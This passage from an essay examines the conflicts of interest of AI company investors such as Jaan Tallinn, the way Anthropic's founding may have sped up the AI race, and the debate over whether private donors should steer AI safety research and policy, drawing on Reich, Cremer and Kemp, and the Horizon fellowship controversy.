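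Critics can say that a company started with money from worried founders is now setting records. Defenders can answer that without Anthropic the frontier would have been only a few months less advanced, and only for about a week. That answer assumes that OpenAI would have moved just as fast with one fewer serious rival, but a near-tie is also what we would expect if competition were speeding up both companies. Rankings can't test the assumption, because every score was achieved while Anthropic was competing.

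The ranking also matters for the benefit S, because a careful company far behind the others would have little influence on them. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was the first of a kind that most large developers now have. Tallinn called the decision to hold back Mythos the first serious counterexample to his view that the companies would not regulate themselves, and he hoped it would ease the pressure on the others. But Anthropic has since weakened its policy, and its rivals are so close that it has little room to slow down. Its reputation for safety also helps it win business customers, as Fortune notes, and their fees help pay for the next model.

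The founders' money probably sped up the AI they fear, though nobody can measure well by how much. The effect was likely largest for DeepMind and OpenAI, which showed others what was possible, and smaller for Anthropic. Whether Anthropic's example has justified its part in this depends on how useful other companies' safety rules are, and those rules have not yet stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model that it badly wanted to release.

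### An owner who warns

A conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to expect certain errors, though it does not show that someone is wrong or dishonest. Someone who owns part of an AI company will probably tend to play down its dangers, oppose strict rules, or prefer rules that hurt competitors more. Tallinn expects this of other people. Asked why some well-informed people dismiss the risk, he cited the writer Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to a man whose job depends on not understanding it.

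His call for a moratorium goes against that prediction. In 2023, when his stake was worth far less, he already wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train a model, and he has asked governments to go further as the stake has grown. The company has not adopted his position. In the week of his BBC interview, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disputed a narrower proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan argued that a cap on that measure alone would push companies towards a riskier kind of training, Dina reports.

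This is good evidence that Tallinn means what he says, though perhaps weaker than it looks from the sums involved, because he would still have about €3 billion if a halt wiped out four fifths of €15.5 billion. Even if he is sincere, his forecast could be wrong or investing could have been unwise.

Tallinn's conflict of interest could still affect his judgement where he has less to lose. He told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen, although he was not sure that anyone should be doing such work. In 2026 Anthropic was again his main example of good behaviour. He may well be right both times, but readers would do better to rely on people who own no shares in the company. Friendship may also affect his judgement. He says he has pretty good relationships with the leaders of the top AI companies and does not find it hard to be friendly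 with people whose work frightens him.

Company leaders have a different incentive. Many of the best researchers believe that AI could get out of control, so a leader who admits the danger can hire them more easily. Tallinn suggested to Hsu that Zuckerberg had to spend billions on recruiting partly because Meta had dismissed the risk. Even so, Tallinn thinks that many of the leaders who warn about AI believe what they say.

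### What could reduce the conflict

Tallinn refused a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw it as a conflict of interest that would hinder his work with the Future of Life Institute. By taking this precaution, he also gave up the most direct kind of influence an investor can have, which weakened one of the main reasons to invest.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest. When Open Philanthropy made its OpenAI grant in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. Readers could take those ties into account, but the people deciding on the grant still had them.

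A pledge to give the profits away removes much of the personal gain. It does less to reduce the interest in a high share price, because the charities that expect the money then share it. A safety group that relies on gifts of Anthropic shares would lose income if it published a finding that made the price fall. Moskovitz and Tuna have reportedly moved some of their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, which also removes much of the personal gain but leaves the recipients of the money with an interest in the share price.

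Trusts can separate control from profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). This addresses the directors' conflict of interest but not an outside investor's. An investor could use a blind trust, in which someone else manages the assets without telling the owner, but an owner who put in one enormous holding would know the trust held it until the trustee sold it.

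Selling the shares is the most complete remedy. The standard objection is that the buyer may not care about safety, and Tallinn wanted to displace such investors. That objection is now weak because public shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic, and Tallinn says he can't make the company act.

A better argument for keeping the shares draws on *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), in which the economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed that a charity may do well to own shares in the kind of company it opposes, because it then has the most money when the problem is worst. Anthropic's shares rise if AI advances quickly, which gives Tallinn more to spend on safety. They fall if governments stop the training, but he then needs the money less.

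The argument works only if he can spend the money in time. At the rate of his 2024 grants, €15.5 billion would last more than 300 years, and he fears that humanity may have only a few years left.

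## Should private donors set the priorities?

If Tallinn tried to give away €15.5 billion in the few years he thinks are left, he would not need anyone's permission. He could decide which research groups grow, which arguments reach ministers and which dangers are underfunded, even though the result would affect everyone. Some political philosophers object to such power even when the donor uses it well.

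### Power that nobody can vote out

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, makes the best-known version of this objection in his 2018 book *Just Giving*. He treats big philanthropy as an exercise of power because it directs private wealth towards public ends. A company fails if nobody buys its products, and a politician can lose the next election. Reich explains in his summary of the book for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that a foundation has no customers or voters, so people who dislike what the Gates Foundation does to schools can't vote Bill Gates out. Foundations also hear little honest criticism, since the people who know their work best are usually hoping for another grant.

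Tax relief makes this worse, in Reich's view, because the public pays for part of the gift. He imagines two Americans who each gave $1,000 to a food bank in 2017. Annie earned about $31,000 and paid tax at 15 per cent, so a deduction would have cut the cost of her gift to $850. Bill earned about $300,000, paid 39 per cent and gave up only $610. The food bank got the same amount from each, but the richer donor got the larger subsidy. (In practice Annie might have got nothing, because only people who itemise their deductions can claim this one.)

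Founders often give shares, which brings a second tax break. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing, would pay 23.8 per cent tax on selling them, and can deduct a gift at 35 per cent. Selling would leave the founder with $762,000. Giving the shares away saves $350,000 of other tax, so the founder is $412,000 worse off than if they had sold, and the public loses $588,000 of revenue. The subsidy is smaller for a founder who would never have sold.

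Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, shares much of this concern about tax. In a July 2026 debate with Reich, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he said that the subsidy for top earners could approach two dollars for every dollar of their own money. But the tax rules explain only part of a rich donor's power. Reich accepts that billionaires would still have far more influence than other people if all tax relief ended. American tax relief may also matter much less to Tallinn, who is Estonian, than to Moskovitz.

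In *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, the political scientist Emma Saunders-Hastings (2022) argues that people should judge philanthropy by its wider political consequences as well as its benefits, especially its effect on relations between donors and other citizens. Even a gift that helps its recipients can be paternalistic, if the donor decides what is good for them, or can take a decision away from the public that ought to make it. This matters a great deal for existential risk because someone who might be saving humanity can claim an almost unlimited benefit. If benefits were all that counted, that claim would excuse almost any amount of control.

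Another worry is that giving improves the donor's reputation. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) compares some philanthropy to gas companies advertising their work with conservationists. She adds that honest attempts to do good can be problematic too.

Berger's main reply is that a large gift is much like a small one. Someone who gives $100 to charity acts on a personal view of what is good and doesn't have to justify it to the public, and Berger sees no reason to set a much higher bar for a billionaire. He also points out that elections leave many out. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, farm animals and people not yet born have no vote in the United States.

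Reich accepts that everyone has a right to a moral view, but he asks why the law should support a donor's view with subsidies, protection and limited accountability. He told Berger that he, like Gates, has ideas about schools while exercising, but that he can't launch a national pilot afterwards, as Gates can.

Paul Brest, a former foundation president, gives a different reply in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*. He argues that companies lobby and advertise whatever foundations do, so barring foundations from funding advocacy would leave civil society weaker against them. This argument is strong for AI, where the companies are very rich, but it doesn't show that the donors' own views deserve extra weight.

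### Does existential risk fit Reich's defence?

Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations. He thinks their lack of accountability can be useful, because they can pay for long, risky experiments that would lose a politician votes or a company its investors. He calls this the discovery argument. His favourite example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Carnegie usually required each town to contribute about 10 per cent a year. When his programme ended, people valued the libraries enough to make their towns take over the full cost.

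Existential risk seems to fit this argument very well, because governments spend too little on preventing it and markets spend even less. According to CSIP Ashoka's review of Reich's book, *Just Giving*, he also allows foundations a role in securing justice between generations, and no injustice to later generations could be greater than preventing them from existing.

Learning from results is harder for donors who try to prevent extinction than for donors who fund libraries. A town can see whether people use its library. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the environmental movement can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but donors who try to prevent extinction have no similar measure. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the field, closed one of its main programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme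 had done more good than harm. A donor's original beliefs matter more when results can't correct a mistaken strategy.

Reich's argument also depends on many foundations trying different things. By one estimate, Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of AI safety grants in 2025. The new fortunes may not spread funding decisions much more widely. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that many of the newly rich will turn to a few organisations close to effective altruism, such as Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy. But Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow advice from organisations like his.

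The last stage of the discovery argument is adoption. Reich says that a successful experiment should "audition" for public support, usually before a legislature. Some donor-funded work on AI has done this; California's legislature, for example, made the safety frameworks that METR's team had proposed a legal requirement. So the discovery argument gives good support to grants for tests, standards and other practices that governments can examine and adopt. It gives much less support to grants that make sense only if one already accepts the donor's theory of the far future. Reich told Berger that bets on events 300 years away are largely guesswork.

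Tallinn fears what AI could do in the next few years, so that criticism doesn't apply to him. But his short timeline weakens another part of the defence of private funding, because foundations have an advantage over elected governments mainly when the payoff is decades away. If AI could kill everyone before the election after next, politicians who believe this have good reason to act now. The case for private money then rests more on politicians' disbelief and the public-good problem than on their short-term thinking.

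(Reich is no opponent of AI safety. According to Reich's CV, he was a senior adviser at the United States AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025.)

### How narrow is the field?

The democratic objection would matter less if donors funded people with many different values. Several critics say they don't.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded criticised their own field. They examined its definitions and reasoning rather than collecting data, and concluded that its methods were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. They singled out what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines utilitarian ethics, longtermism and transhumanism, and measures a catastrophe by how much future value it would destroy. Most people do not hold this view. In a 2024 version, they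 add that the approach suits the interests of elites who themselves contribute to the risk. They want a more diverse field and more democratic control over the policies it recommends.

Defenders replied that a small field attracts the people who care about it most. Longtermists are overrepresented in existential risk research but scarce in the rest of public life, so people with each moral outlook can concentrate on what they value. This is a fair answer while researchers are only writing papers, but it is less convincing once they advise governments on rules that bind everybody.

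Cremer said afterwards that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. People had disagreed about whether to publish it, and about whether donors might stop funding the authors or their institutes. That is one side's account, and it doesn't show that any donor threatened anyone. But researchers may keep quiet even without a threat if most of their funding comes from a few people who know one another.

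The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* argues on more practical grounds that it is prudent to develop several approaches, because the evidence is too sparse for anyone to make a decisive case for one. Tallinn's grants to rival groups follow similar logic, although he chooses which groups receive them.

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, published an editorial in Science, *AI safety on whose terms?* They argued that making a model obey its developers is only part of safety, because harm also depends on who controls the model and how institutions use it. They described the field as a "near-monoculture", which Campos and Schiff trace to the influence of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. The editorial was too short to test this description.

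*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published in *First Monday* in 2024, examines how such a culture sustains itself. It covers four settings where members meet and produce ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A newcomer can move from one to the next while meeting much the same people and assumptions. The founder of Apollo Research followed such a path, from Bostrom's book to a grant and then a training programme. The paper explains well how agreement can spread without new evidence. It can't show that the shared beliefs are false, and medicine and physics also train their own recruits.

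Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, who also traced the field's history with Beard, made a much harsher attack in the same journal that year. They grouped seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They followed the movements' ideas and leading figures back through the twentieth century and argued that the wish to build general AI has roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They would rather engineers built systems for specific tasks, which people can define and test.

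Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine Asterisk, which Coefficient funds, that the acronym treats very different people as one movement and takes philosophical thought experiments out of context. The category does include both people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. Still, the history is relevant to whose picture of a good future donors are paying for. Gebru and Torres's advice about specific systems is also close to Dobbe's, which doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

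Roytburg and Miller provide the best numbers on the gap between researchers on AI safety and those on AI ethics, the field concerned with bias, fairness and other present harms. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 conference papers, of which 609 mixed the two subjects. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one category. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

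The gap is real but may be smaller than the headline result suggests. People who study different subjects rarely write together anyway, and 51 per cent of these repeat authors had work that matched both sets of keywords. The top 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two groups, but this dependence on a few people was only slightly weaker, at 52.9 per cent, when the labels were shuffled. Safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences, as the two fields had almost equal numbers of papers. The study didn't examine funding, so it can't show whether donors caused the divide. Ethics researchers often argue that safety work is a distraction, while safety researchers complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

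### The argument over Washington

The charge of narrowness became a political dispute in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had largely created the year before. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI laws each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

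It had also given much larger sums to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, and RAND received more than $15 million in spring 2023. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a plan to license advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

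Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, false information and privacy, and that licences would protect the leading companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected on ethical grounds to fellows working on any subject in which their funder has a policy interest. The funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

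The organisations rejected most of this. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon said it did not screen the fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. RAND said its rules kept funders from influencing its findings, and that Alstott's plan was private only because it was unfinished. Open Philanthropy also argued that licences would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than small companies, which build less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

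Politico found one document that fits poorly with these answers. An Open Philanthropy page from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. Even so, a fellow is a junior adviser whom a senator can ignore, and Congress never passed the licensing plan. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows, because Congress employs too few technical experts of its own. Meta alone spent about $19 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2023, more than six times the cost of the first Horizon group. The fellowships gave donors unusual access, but there is only weak evidence that they gave donors control.

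In November 2025 David Sacks revived the charge from the right, calling the network a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He feared that donors would hold American companies back, whereas Raji had feared that they would shield AI companies from rules about present harms. He shared her suspicion about competition, and a month earlier had accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the company they are supposed to restrain. Amodei answered that Anthropic supported much of the administration's AI policy, and that the California law it had backed exempted smaller developers. The New York Times reported at the end of November that Sacks himself held stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest.

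Both sides then prepared to spend on the 2026 elections. The table shows what the main groups had raised, or reportedly planned to spend, as of February 2026.

| Group | What it wanted | Money, in $ million | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules instead of strict state laws | 125 raised in 2025 | Andreessen's firm; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife |
| Meta's campaign groups | State politicians friendly to AI | 65 planned | Meta |
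| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | 20 from Anthropic, towards a goal of at least 50 | Anthropic |

On these early figures, the groups that wanted lighter rules had about $190 million, nearly four times Public First's minimum goal. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The largest known gift on the other side also came from an AI company, so the contest was partly between companies, not only between the industry and worried philanthropists. Public First Action is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, so it is hard to know how much technology founders gave.

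Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025 came to $351 million, well above the $190 million, and someone who agrees with Sacks could cite that difference. But those grants paid for things like technical research and training, and American law bars charities from spending on candidates. Companies also have lobbyists, advertising and products that a billion people use. A founder's election spending can fail, too. In 2022 a group funded by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to help Carrick Flynn, a candidate who wanted to prevent pandemics, and Flynn lost the primary by a wide margin.

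### Ways to share the decisions

Reich judges donors who try to change policy by whether a legislature or the public has the last word. That is a sensible minimum, but by the time a proposal reaches a vote, donors may already have decided which experts are available to advise on it. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, therefore asks how the public should govern foundations as well as whether they can be justified.

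Publishing grant lists is the easiest remedy. Coefficient and Tallinn's fund already do this, and Weiss-Blatt could not have drawn her map without such records. Many foundations are far more secretive, and fewer than 10 per cent of American ones have a website, according to figures Reich cites in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. But a list does not reveal everything that matters. A senator's constituents should also be able to see that an adviser's salary comes from Horizon and that Horizon's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the donor's power, because people who dislike a grant can complain about it but can't change it.

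Tallinn's fund goes further by having separate tracks for freedom and fairness. But only about 5% of the money went through the Fairness Track in 2025. Tallinn also decides how far to trust each adviser, so the tracks bring in other values only as far as he finds them persuasive.

Reich suggests a form of peer review in which other foundations or grant recipients periodically assess a donor's strategy. He compares big donors with tenured professors, who are hard to dismiss but still face their colleagues' criticism. Such reviews would help most if the reviewers included people who reject the donor's assumptions. Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed panels of safety and ethics researchers for conferences, and a foundation could use similar panels for some of its grants.

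With public funding, people who answer to an elected government set the priorities. In October 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI, in a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. This is a good model for a donor who wants to add money without choosing which projects receive it. But governments change their priorities. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety". A researcher whose work embarrasses ministers may still need a private donor.

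Citizens' panels would shift the most power away from donors. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents, selected to reflect the country's population, decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance, and they divided it among 77 organisations. Such a panel could judge how to weigh present harms against a small chance of extinction, which is a question of values. It would be less able to judge which of two interpretability projects is likely to work, and it could not include future generations.

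Donors can also refuse to give up control. One objection to Cremer's proposals was that a movement does not own its donors' money, and a founder who loses control may give less. That is a reason to start with a small share of the money. A tenth of what Tallinn's fund recommended in 2025 would have been about $3.4 million, almost twice what the Fairness Track directed.
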